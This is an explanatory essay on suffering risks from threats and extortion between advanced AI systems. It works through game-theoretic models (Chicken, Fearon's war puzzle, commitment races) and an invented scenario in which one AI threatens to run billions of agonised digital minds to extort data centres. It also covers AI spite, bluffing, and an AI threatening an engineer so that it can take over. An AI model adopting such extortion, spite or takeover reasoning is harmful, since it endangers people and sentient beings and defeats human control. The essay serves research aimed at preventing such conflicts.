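# Threats and extortion between advanced AI systems as a route to outcomes worse than extinction

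## What are a suffering risk, a threat and an executed threat?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause a significant amount of suffering relative to expected future suffering, where each possible amount is weighted by its probability. Researchers have studied such risks under that name since the mid-2010s, and many of them worry most about artificial intelligence. They are particularly concerned about a scenario in which two powerful AI systems, or two groups of people with such systems, want incompatible things. One threatens to cause something terrible unless the other gives way, the other refuses, and the first carries out the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, wrote in December 2019 that strategic threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering".

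Fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on suffering risks, according to *'S-risks'*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which lists two key organisations. The older one, the Center on Long-Term Risk, started in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, according to its *Transparency* page. It developed as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and for years its research arm was called the Foundational Research Institute. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its present name in March of that year, after moving to London and shifting its strategy towards s-risk research. It has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021, and the Swiss foundation ceased operations in 2025. Its main research subject is still conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*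 (2025).

The Center for Reducing Suffering has a broader remit that includes moral philosophy. Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded it in 2020, and Vinding left in 2026 to do independent research, according to his *About* page. Its researchers develop suffering-focused views, which are moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or additional good lives. They too consider escalating conflict a plausible cause of very bad futures, according to the center's *About us* page.

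### How much suffering counts

The definition at the head of this section revises an earlier one, under which an s-risk had to involve suffering "vastly exceeding" all that had existed on Earth until then. Readers of the 2019 text found this too broad. If a slightly more competent humanity settled thousands of planets, each about as happy and as miserable as Earth is today, total suffering would far exceed everything in history. The earlier definition would then count as an s-risk a future that many people would call a moderate success. Another reader pointed out that an intergalactic civilisation would qualify if it spent 0.01% of its resources on simulations or video games whose characters can suffer.

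The Center on Long-Term Risk later changed the wording and edited the 2019 text to match. The new definition judges whether suffering is "significant" by comparing it with the suffering expected in the future, counting only what people can still influence. If a larger future contains more suffering, the threshold therefore rises too. The definition is somewhat vague, though, because nobody can say with confidence how much suffering to expect, and it gives no number for "significant".

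Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) does not adopt the change and keeps an absolute threshold, under which suffering has to exceed its current level by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming falls short of that, although people now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat. 80,000 Hours also records a looser usage, in which an s-risk is the risk of an outcome worse than human extinction. The organisation guesses that such outcomes are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction.

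Extinction ends whatever was bad about human life as well as whatever was good. A future without sentient beings contains no suffering, but one with survivors can contain a great deal. The 80,000 Hours profile gives the example of a permanent totalitarian dictatorship whose subjects suffer indefinitely, and considers what would happen if it learned to settle space. Anyone who thinks some lives are worse than no life can consider such a future worse than extinction. People differ widely on how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness, so they also differ on how bad a future must be before extinction would be better.

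### Incidental, agential and natural risks

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they arise. Incidental s-risks are by-products of pursuing a goal when the efficient way to reach it involves suffering and nobody cares enough to accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. Future examples might include detailed simulations, run for research or entertainment, whose inhabitants can feel, or artificial learners that suffer from the penalty signals used to train them. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer at all. Natural s-risks involve no responsible agent. The standard example is wild animal suffering on many planets, which Baumann thinks is less worrying than the other kinds because there is no sign of life elsewhere. If human settlers carried wildlife to those planets, the suffering would count as incidental.

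Agential s-risks come from agents who cause harm on purpose. Familiar motives are sadism, hatred of an outgroup and the wish to punish. Threats also belong in this category, and Baumann mentions that parties to an escalating war might threaten worst-case outcomes to force the other side to yield. Threats fit a little awkwardly, though, because a threatener, unlike a sadist, wants something other than the victim's suffering and would prefer not to have to carry out the harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* makes the same point about AI systems in conflict, which might create something terrible as a tactic even if none of them values harm for its own sake.

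This is why threats stand out among the ways AI might deliberately cause suffering. In a comment under the 2019 text, taken from the *Alignment Newsletter* (a digest of AI safety research), the writer observes that an amoral AI system has no obvious reason to want humans to suffer rather than not exist. A dispute with someone who cares about humans could give it such a reason.

The scenario also does not require an AI system that disobeys. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. According to the *Beginner's guide*, intent alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

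Baumann warns that his scenarios in all these categories are informed guesses, and that together they might make up only a small fraction of s-risks, with the rest being ones nobody has thought of yet.

### A threat against a bakery

A threat is an announcement that the threatener will harm the target if the target does, or fails to do, a particular thing. Suppose a man tells a bakery owner that he will smash her front window unless she gives him 300 dollars. A smashed window would cost her 2,000 dollars in glass and lost trade. Smashing it would also expose him to a risk of arrest that he would pay 100 dollars to avoid.

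This is extortion, a demand for a concession (the 300 dollars) backed by a threat of harm (breaking the window) that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. If the man had instead emptied the till while the baker was in the back room, he would have been a thief and would not have needed her to agree to anything. The economist Thomas Schelling draws this distinction in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, where he separates taking something by brute force from coercing someone into giving it. Coercion needs the victim's cooperation, so the baker has to know what the man wants and believe that paying will save the window. If she thinks he will smash it anyway, she has no reason to pay.

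Extortion also differs from hard bargaining, though the distinction is less clear. When the baker's flour supplier says he will stop deliveries unless she pays more, he too is attaching a consequence to a demand. But refusing him only leaves her where she would have been without him, whereas refusing the man with the brick may leave her worse off than if he had never come in. This comparison depends on a "default option", a notion that *Factors of extortion scenarios* acknowledges is vague. The essay suggests taking the default to be whatever the agent would have done if it were just pursuing its own aims. Some cases are still hard to classify. If a gang is already breaking windows in the street, a man who offers to guard the bakery for 300 dollars is selling a service, but if he runs the gang, he is an extortionist, and the baker may not be able to tell which.

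The baker might reply that if he touches the window, she will go to the police and see the case through. This is a deterrent threat, meant only to keep the other party from doing something. Carrying it out after he has broken the glass would be retaliation, which is harm in response to harm. Most people consider her threat legitimate but not his. The mechanism is much the same in both, and Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, analysed blackmail and deterrence with a single game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes.

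Suppose the baker is certain to retaliate by having the man prosecuted, which would cost him a further 1,000 dollars and her 400 dollars in lost working days. Smashing the window would then cost him 1,100 dollars in total and her 2,400 dollars. This makes the threat less attractive to him, but it also makes the outcome worse for both of them if he smashes the window anyway.

### The threats that fail

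If we again ignore the police, the encounter can end in four ways. The figures are gains and losses in dollars, compared with an ordinary day when the man never comes in.

| What happens | Baker | Man | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| He makes no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He threatens and she pays | −300 | +300 | 0 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he smashes the window | −2,000 | −100 | −2,100 |

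The last row is an executed threat, a threat whose harm the threatener actually inflicts, usually after the target has refused the demand. It is the only row in which anything is destroyed, and both the threatener and the target prefer every other row to it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 research agenda describes executing threats as an inefficiency because, in addition to the target's losses, the threatener uses up resources doing the harm and sometimes risks reprisals.

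Once the baker has refused, the man gets no money whether he smashes the window or walks away. Smashing it would cost him 100 dollars and walking away would cost him nothing, so a baker who thinks he is calculating will expect him to walk away and has little reason to pay. If she is unsure and cares only about today's money, paying makes sense if she thinks the chance of a smashed window is above 15 percent, because 15 percent of her 2,000 dollar loss is the 300 dollars he demands.

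The man needs a credible commitment, which binds his future conduct in a way that others can verify or have good reason to believe. One technique on Ellsberg's list is to put up a forfeit. The man could give 500 dollars to a friend, who keeps it unless the baker pays or the window is broken. If the baker refuses, walking away would then cost him 500 dollars, while smashing the window would cost only 100. Another technique is to bind himself irrevocably, which Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares to an army burning the bridge behind it so that it can't retreat. Either commitment helps him only if the baker learns of it before she decides whether to pay. If she learns of it after refusing, it only makes him more likely to smash the window.

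If she believes the commitment, she pays and the window isn't broken. As Schelling wrote, "Successful threats are those that do not have to be carried out." In the argument about AI, the suffering therefore comes from threats that fail, where the target refuses and the threatener follows through.

Successful threats still do damage. The baker is 300 dollars poorer, and she has shown the neighbourhood that she pays when threatened. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann treats this as a separate problem from execution, because extortion drains the target's resources and may hand them to someone malicious, who becomes more powerful. In a borderline case, a threatener inflicts part of the harm early to show that he is serious, for example by breaking a small side pane before he names his price. Some of the harm then occurs even if the baker pays.

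Those losses matter, but they are small compared with the harm that s-risk researchers have in mind, where the broken window stands for the suffering of a vast number of beings. The amount of that harm depends on how often threats fail and how bad the results are when they do, and the number of threats made doesn't reliably indicate either. If the man threatens twenty shops and they all pay, he breaks no windows, but if he threatens only three and one refuses, he may well break one.

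## How could a threat between AI systems cause suffering on a vast scale?

Most possible goals for an AI have nothing to do with suffering, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in its *Beginner's guide*, so most failures to align an AI with human aims would not produce one that aims to increase it. Keeping people alive in pain would use some of such a system's resources and usually gain it nothing.

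Someone who is indifferent to suffering can still have a reason to cause it in a dispute with someone who cares. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If Bob didn't care about animals either, she would have no reason to mistreat them. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

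The same holds if Bob is an AI. If its developers succeed in giving it humane values, any rival that wants something from it can threaten to cause suffering, a threat that wouldn't work on an AI that cares only about making steel. A humane AI can't use the same threat against an indifferent rival, so it has to threaten the rival's property instead. Humane values may still be well worth having, since an AI without them would not object to incidental suffering, such as that of minds it uses for labour or research.

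A humane AI's exposure to threats depends partly on how many others share its values. If several powerful agents care about the same thing, they can join in punishing anyone who threatens it, and a threatener who shares the value would damage its own interests. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* also mentions that spreading one's values makes extortionists more likely to target them.

Giving an AI humane values might also bring it close to causing suffering in another way. Yudkowsky (2017) warns in *Hyperexistential separation* that an AI containing an exact representation of human values is close in design to one that pursues their opposite. A bug at OpenAI caused a similar reversal on a small scale, leading a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them. A threat from a rival could cause suffering without any such mistake by the developers.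 Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a version of the same page, suggests a remedy that might help with both problems, which is to have the AI treat death and everything worse than death as a single category of events to avoid. A blackmailer would have less leverage over an AI that ranked torture no lower than death.

### From a dispute to an executed threat

A dispute between AI systems could lead to mass suffering through several steps, each of which rests on assumptions. In an invented example, two AI systems each control 100 data centres in orbit around the Sun. One, the caretaker, works for an alliance of governments and tries to protect anything that can feel, including digital minds (minds that run on computers instead of brains). The other, the builder, tries to build as much machinery as possible and doesn't care about minds. Both want the orbits nearest the Sun, where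 the light is strongest.

The story needs at least two powerful agents, because an AI that had already taken control of everything would have nobody to threaten. It also needs a dispute that the two can't easily settle by trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill are generally hopeful about trade, because superintelligent negotiators would have plenty of time to find deals that suit everyone. They are least hopeful when the parties value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. The builder values resources this way, and the caretaker may too, because it can always find more minds to protect.

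Next, the builder has to find out what the caretaker most wants to avoid. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* points out that a target could protect itself by hiding or misrepresenting its values, because the threatener could not then pick the most effective threat. The caretaker can hardly do this, since its governments have published its aims and it protects digital minds openly.

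The builder demands ten of the caretaker's data centres. If it doesn't get them, it will permanently use two of its own to run human-like minds in constant agony, with a billion minds in each. The caretaker would give up one data centre to spare 50 million minds that fate, so it considers the suffering of two billion as bad as losing 40 data centres.

Two of the assumptions here are about technology. Computers must be able to run that many minds, and the builder must be able to bind itself in a way the caretaker can check. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* supposes that some groups could do this by modifying themselves or forming binding commitments. The builder puts the two data centres under a separate program and lets the caretaker inspect its code. The program will start running the minds on a fixed date unless the ten centres have changed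 hands by then.

The caretaker would lose ten data centres by giving in, and if the threat were carried out, its loss would be equivalent to 40. It therefore does better to give in if it thinks the chance of the threat being carried out is above 25 percent. It puts that chance at 20 percent because it suspects that the builder has kept a hidden way to stop the program, so it refuses. The builder has no such way to stop it, and the program starts on the fixed date even though the builder no longer gains anything from it. The builder is left with two fewer data centres, and two billion minds are in agony with no foreseeable end.

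The last assumption is that nobody can prevent this. The caretaker could attack the two data centres, but the builder can defend them, and an attack might start a war. A court could in principle forbid such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether any legal system could do so reliably. One reason is that current laws against extortion and blackmail don't cover every threat that would make the world worse.

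Two data centres are only 1 percent of those the two systems own. But by Moorhouse and MacAskill's arithmetic, the worst possible threats would make the future bad on balance if they took up even 1 percent of all resources and bads weighed 100 times as much as goods.

### How large a threat would the builder choose?

A system that can run two billion minds can presumably run 20 billion, so it might seem that the builder would always threaten the worst it can do. Baumann gives a reason to doubt this. Call the demand D, the cost to the threatener of carrying out the threat C, and the harm to the target H. The essay then describes any act of extortion with three ratios:

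- D/C compares what the threatener hopes to gain with what it may lose. For the builder's threat this is 10/2, or 5.
- D/(H − D) compares what the target loses by paying with the further loss it risks by refusing. For the caretaker this is 10/30, or about 0.33.
- H/C compares the harm to the target with the cost to the threatener. Here it is 40/2, or 20.

As a rule of thumb, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second is below 1 and the third is above 1. The builder's threat meets all three conditions. If the builder makes the threat bigger without changing the demand, the third ratio stays at 20 but the first two fall, and the fall in the first works against the builder.

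| Data centres the builder commits | Minds in agony | Harm to the caretaker, in data centres | D/C | D/(H − D) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 billion | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 billion | 40 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 billion | 100 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 200 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 20 billion | 400 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Under these rules, the builder would commit between one and ten data centres. If it committed fewer than one, the further harm from refusing would be smaller than the payment. If it committed more than ten, it would stand to lose more than it is asking for.

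It is less clear where in that range a threatener would settle, and Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists the choice of threat size as an open question. In the story, a bigger threat would have worked. If the builder had committed five data centres, the caretaker would have faced a loss of 100, and giving in would have made sense at any chance of execution above 10 percent. The caretaker put that chance at 20 percent. Larger threats may therefore fail less often but do more damage when they fail, and it isn't obvious which effect matters more for total suffering.

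The upper limit exists only because the builder counts carrying out the threat as a loss. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on testing AI systems, lists traits that could make an AI more dangerous in a conflict. One is spite, a preference for frustrating what others want. A spiteful builder would count some of the caretaker's loss as a gain, and might go well past ten data centres. The list also includes a tendency to make large threats and a tolerance for risk, which would make an AI more willing to enter a conflict.

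### Would a threat to destroy something work as well?

If the builder could get what it wants by threatening to wreck the caretaker's data centres, it would not need to make anyone suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such threats less worrying. They think a threatener can generally get more leverage with the same resources by causing harm than by destroying or withholding an equivalent amount of good.

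They state this as a general tendency and don't calculate it, but the story suggests why it could be true. The builder would have to get past the caretaker's defences to wreck its data centres, and would be destroying what it hopes to acquire. But it can run suffering minds on its own machines without touching anything the caretaker owns. Destruction is also limited, because the caretaker has only 100 data centres to lose.

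The builder would have to threaten property anyway if the target were an AI indifferent to suffering, and ordinary threats may work better against human beings too. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an essay in favour of discussing s-risks openly, gives the example of telling the president of the United States that an enormous number of simulated beings will be tortured unless he does as he is told. He would think the speaker was crazy and ignore the threat, whereas one identifiable American victim might affect his chances of re-election. Even a philosopher who takes simulated beings seriously has a family, a career and research funding, which are easier to threaten.

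This is a good objection to the idea that threats of digital suffering would sway most people alive today, but it applies less to the caretaker, which has no family or career and whose stated aims cover digital minds. Even so, if the builder could secure the same ten data centres with fewer resources by cutting off the caretaker's electricity, a builder without spite would do that instead of making the threat.

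### Can digital minds suffer, and could the target tell?

Some theories of consciousness imply that a digital mind with the right structure could suffer. If no digital mind can suffer, the builder's program harms nobody, even if the caretaker believes it does. A threatener could still use humans or animals, but it would have to capture or breed them and could not copy them like software. Much of the potential for suffering on a vast scale therefore depends on digital minds, although wildlife or settlers on many planets could also be very numerous.

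The caretaker can take a threat against digital minds seriously without being certain that they can suffer. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, a text on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's website, compares this uncertainty to that of people about to fumigate a building who hear what might be knocking from inside. It recommends precautions, especially if they are easy and inexpensive. An AI that follows this sensible advice will give some weight to minds that might be able to feel, and a threatener can exploit that.

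Suppose the caretaker thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the builder's minds can feel, and discounts the harm accordingly. It now considers each data centre full of them as bad as losing five centres instead of 20. The builder's original threat is then as bad as losing ten centres, which is no worse than meeting the demand, so the caretaker gains nothing by giving in even if it is sure that the builder will follow through. By Baumann's rules of thumb, the builder now needs to commit at least four data centres instead of one.

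If the caretaker's estimate drops to 10 percent, the minimum rises to ten data centres, which is also the most the builder can sensibly use. Below 10 percent, no threat of this kind meets all three conditions. Doubt about digital sentience makes such extortion less attractive, but a threatener who goes ahead anyway has to threaten more minds.

The caretaker also has to know what the builder is running. A program that prints pleas for mercy is easy to write, and no accepted test distinguishes it from a mind that means them. A builder that only wants data centres would prefer the fake if it took fewer resources and was just as convincing. The caretaker can work this out too, which gives it a further reason to discount the threat.

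A reliable test for sentience would have many benefits, but it would remove this protection. The builder could then prove that its minds feel, and those minds would suffer if the caretaker still refused. Without such a test, the builder might partly convince the caretaker by copying the brains of particular people, if the technology allowed it, because the caretaker would find it harder to doubt that a working copy of a human brain can feel.

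### Who threatens whom

Extortion between two AI systems, as with the caretaker and the builder, is only one of several possibilities. *Research priorities for preventing threats* distinguishes threats by whether they are retaliation or extortion, and by whether the threatener and the target are human or AI. It asks what share of the expected harm comes from each kind but gives no estimate.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which an AI wants an engineer to connect it to the internet so that it can take over the world. If he refuses, it will look for another way to take over, and it threatens to kill him if it succeeds. The AI may be able to predict the engineer far better than he can predict it. But he may doubt the threat, because the AI would have no further reason to hurt him once it had won, and he need not give in at all if he can switch it off. This threat endangers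 only one person. A human target who controlled far more resources would be worth a larger threat, though perhaps a conventional one.

Humans can also make these threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2019 account of the danger includes "AI-assisted humans" as well as powerful AI agents. A dictator with an obedient AI and 100 data centres could make the same demand as the builder. But the caretaker would have more ways to deter him, since it could threaten his life or freedom.

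A threat to retaliate could also cause this suffering, even without a demand. Suppose the builder had demanded nothing and only warned that it would run the two billion minds if the caretaker attacked its factories. An accident then destroys a factory, the builder blames the caretaker, and the program starts. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats retaliatory threats as comparably worrying to extortion.

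Retaliation may also be harder to keep in proportion. Many people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an AI could learn vengeful tendencies by imitating human data. Taylor wants to measure these tendencies in AI systems, but this is difficult because researchers must distinguish excessive punishment from useful deterrence.

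With more than two parties, several threateners might pick the same target and outbid one another with ever larger threats. The target could not meet all their demands, so at least one threatener would probably carry out its threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that such auctions may not work well, because a target facing many extortionists has a stronger reason to refuse them all to deter others.

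## Why would a capable agent carry out a threat that gains it nothing?

Once the caretaker refuses, the builder can only lose by carrying out its threat. A system clever enough to make such a threat should be able to foresee this, so it isn't obvious why a refusal would ever lead to the harm.

A footnote in *Research priorities for preventing threats* makes the puzzle harder by supposing that the two systems can predict each other perfectly. The builder then makes the threat only if it predicts that the caretaker will give in, so it never has to carry the threat out and nobody suffers.

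A reader replied in a comment that a threatener might choose not to predict how its target will respond. The builder could commit to making the threat regardless of what kind of agent the caretaker is, and make this believable by refusing to read the caretaker's source code. A policy of never yielding would then not protect the caretaker, because the builder would not know about it. The caretaker could likewise commit to refusing without reading the builder's code. If both do this, the caretaker refuses and the program starts. The reader also doubts that AI systems could predict each other perfectly, since they will probably be too complicated for anyone to prove much from their code.

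### Why rational states fight wars

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war, because it leaves both sides worse off than some agreement they could have made beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two people who can keep 100 dollars if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, each can pay 20 dollars to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least 31 dollars.

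More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and that by fighting, A and B would lose the equivalent of shares a and b of whatever they are fighting over. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer to war any peaceful split that gives A more than p − a and less than p + b. This range is wider when the war would be more destructive.

Fearon therefore finds it too quick to say that states fight because no world government stops them, or because each expects to gain more than it loses. Neither fact explains why they pass up a deal that both would prefer. He finds three explanations that could hold even for rational leaders:

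- They have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it.
- They can't trust each other to keep to a deal.
- They can't divide the thing they are fighting over. Fearon considers this explanation the weakest, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain.

### Private information and bluffing

The caretaker refused because it suspected that the builder had kept a hidden way to stop the program. The suspicion was wrong, but the builder could not have corrected it just by denying it, because a bluffing builder would have denied it too. As long as some threateners bluff, a target can have good reason to refuse, and it will sometimes refuse a threatener that isn't bluffing.

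The builder may also be unsure how likely the caretaker thinks it is that digital minds can feel. Suppose that nobody doubts the builder's commitment this time, and that the builder sees an 80 percent chance that the caretaker considers the threat as bad as losing 12 data centres and a 20 percent chance that it considers it only as bad as losing eight. If the builder demands seven centres, the caretaker gives them up in either case. If it demands 11, it has an 80 percent chance of getting them and a 20 percent chance of losing two centres by carrying out the threat, for an average gain of 8.4. A builder that only wants data centres will therefore demand 11, even though this creates a 20 percent chance that the minds will suffer.

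*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the same trade-off between states. A more generous offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the side that makes it, and the best offer usually carries some risk of war. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 essay by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues more generally that a conflict that turns out to be costly for everyone can still have been worth risking.

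A caretaker that would lose only eight centres' worth would gladly tell the builder, which would then lower its demand. But a caretaker with more to lose would make the same claim, so the builder needs proof. AI systems may be better than humans at providing it. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) suggests that they could make copies of themselves for others to inspect. Sometimes the possibility of proof is enough to make everyone reveal everything, because others assume that anyone who stays silent is hiding something.

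Some secrets, such as a weakness in a system's defences, are dangerous to reveal. Copies of the two systems could therefore inspect each other in isolation and report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies how transparent computer agents might use disclosure to avoid the losses that private information causes. However, Clifton warns that early AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another, and that a system that stops to make itself more transparent may fall behind its rivals.

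Private information doesn't make conflict certain either. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, the builder makes the same demand whether or not the minds end up suffering.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Even without secrets, a deal may fail because one side will later want to break it. A declining state may attack a rising rival now if the rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. In Powell's simple model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and waiting raises the rival's chance of winning by Δ. A sufficiently patient state attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the state attacks when waiting would raise the rival's chance of winning by more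 than 25 percentage points.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks that such shifts in power are especially likely in a conflict between AI systems and humans, because AI capabilities can jump as developers add data and computing power. A concession can also shift power. Ten more data centres would make it easier for the builder to demand another ten, so the caretaker may refuse the first demand unless the builder can bind itself not to make more.

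If the two sides can't divide what they want, they could draw lots for it. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, extends an argument of Powell's to a simulated war. Two countries want the same territory, worth v to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost each of them c, so fighting is worth pv − c to the first and (1 − p)v − c to the second. If they both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can simulate the war and give the territory to the winner. Each then expects to gain c more than by fighting. With Fearon's figures, each expects 50 dollars instead of 30. Fearon mentions that Mafia families seem to have avoided some wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

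The loser of a simulated war may still decide to fight a real one. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are another problem of trust, which leaves two of Fearon's three explanations for war. Agents that could bind themselves to any agreement would overcome the trust problem, but they could also bind themselves to carry out threats.

### The game of Chicken

Two agents can each expect the other to back down, even if neither has secrets and both can commit perfectly. The usual model is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs below are from Clifton's 2020 research agenda, with the first driver's listed first.

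| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---:|---:|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a dispute over a threat, the crash is the executed threat.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, but the game doesn't determine which one swerves. In a third, both choose at random. If one driver drives on with probability q, the other gets an average payoff of −q from swerving and (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, from driving on. These are equal when q is 0.1, so each driver drives on one time in ten and they crash in 1 percent of encounters.

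If each driver loses K in a crash instead of 10, the same calculation has each of them driving on with probability 1/K. They then crash with probability 1/K², so each loses an average of 1/K per encounter from crashes. When K is 10, that average is 0.1. When K is 1,000, they crash once in a million encounters and the average is 0.001. It seems that we should worry least about the worst threats, because everyone takes so much care to avoid them.

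### When the threatener has little to lose

The calculation assumes that a crash is equally bad for both drivers, but carrying out a threat may harm the threatener far less than it harms the target. Suppose the threatener loses K₁ in a crash and the target loses K₂, both greater than 1. In the random equilibrium, each drives on just often enough that the other does equally well on average by swerving or driving on, so the threatener drives on with probability 1/K₂ and the target with probability 1/K₁. The chance of a crash is therefore 1/(K₁K₂), and the target's average loss from crashes is K₂ times that, or 1/K₁.

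The target's average loss therefore depends only on the threatener's loss from a crash. If the threatener's loss falls from 10 to 2, the target's average loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5, however bad the crash would be for the target. If the threatener's loss falls below 1, the threatener would rather crash than swerve alone, so it always drives on, and only the target can prevent a crash by swerving. The calculation counts only losses that the two drivers care about. If the caretaker doubts that digital minds can feel and gives their suffering too little weight, the true loss is larger.

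Spite can further reduce what an agent loses by carrying out a threat. If the builder carries out its threat, it loses two data centres and the caretaker loses the equivalent of 40. If the builder counts 4 percent of the caretaker's loss as a gain to itself, it recovers the equivalent of 1.6 of its two centres. Above 5 percent, it gains by running the minds and needs no device to bind itself to the threat. But it might then run them even after the caretaker has given in, so the caretaker would have less reason to give in.

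Clifton (2022) thinks pure spite, in which an agent wants only to make another as badly off as possible, is quite unlikely. Milder spite makes conflict more likely by shrinking the range of deals that both sides prefer to a fight. In Fearon's example, a person without spite will accept any share above 30 dollars. If each person minds the other receiving a dollar half as much as losing one, neither will accept less than about 43 dollars. If they mind both equally, the only deal left is an even split, which is no better for either of them than fighting.

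An agent with unforgiving preferences may prefer to punish its opponent indefinitely rather than settle for less than it wanted. If two such agents want different settlements, they will behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to make one.

Developers could produce spiteful preferences without meaning to. If they select AI systems for beating opponents rather than for their absolute scores, a system can benefit from harming an opponent even if this also lowers its own score. Biologists have proposed a similar explanation for how spite evolves. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward spite.

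### Racing to commit

The reassuring result also assumes that the drivers play an equilibrium. If each driver loses 10 in a crash, driving on is the best choice when the other driver is less than 10 percent likely to do the same. If both drivers estimate that chance at 5 percent, both drive on and crash.

Suppose instead that each driver drives on in 5 percent of encounters however bad a crash would be, perhaps because their designers fixed their behaviour before anyone knew the stakes. They crash once in 400 encounters. Their average loss per encounter is 0.025 if the loss in a crash is 10, 2.5 if it is 1,000, and 2,500 if it is a million. The average loss grows in proportion to the severity of a crash, so the worst threats are the most worrying.

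An agent might deliberately commit to its behaviour early. In Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it and can still steer. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose acts purely for their expected consequences may race to make such commitments. He calls these agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. When two such agents meet, each therefore gains by committing first.

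Being first in this race depends on what the agents know when they commit. If each commits before learning of the other's commitment, neither can adapt to the other, even if one committed earlier. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each decide early on to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where that solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other judges bullying by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

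The choice of bargaining solution can lead to quite different demands. Suppose two systems are dividing 100 data centres, and the first can use all of them but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If the first insists on 67 and the second insists on 50, each sees the other as a bully. Kokotajlo imagines two such systems meeting many years later and becoming locked into all-out war.

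Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit first pushes even powerful AIs to make commitments before they have thought enough to be wise. They would all benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each benefits from committing early. He thinks brutal threats are fairly rare among humans because humans are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which he says could have gone very badly if she had been able to commit to it. An AI might be able to commit itself just by altering its own code.

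Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between commitments from ending in disaster.

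It is also unclear how well AI systems will be able to bind themselves. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that systems built like today's might be as opaque to one another as human brains are. They could ask a much more capable arbitrator to examine them, but that might not be worthwhile. A simple automatic device, such as the builder's separate program, is easier to check. The essay suggests that early AI systems may be poor at commitment and that their successors may become good at it after redesigning themselves.

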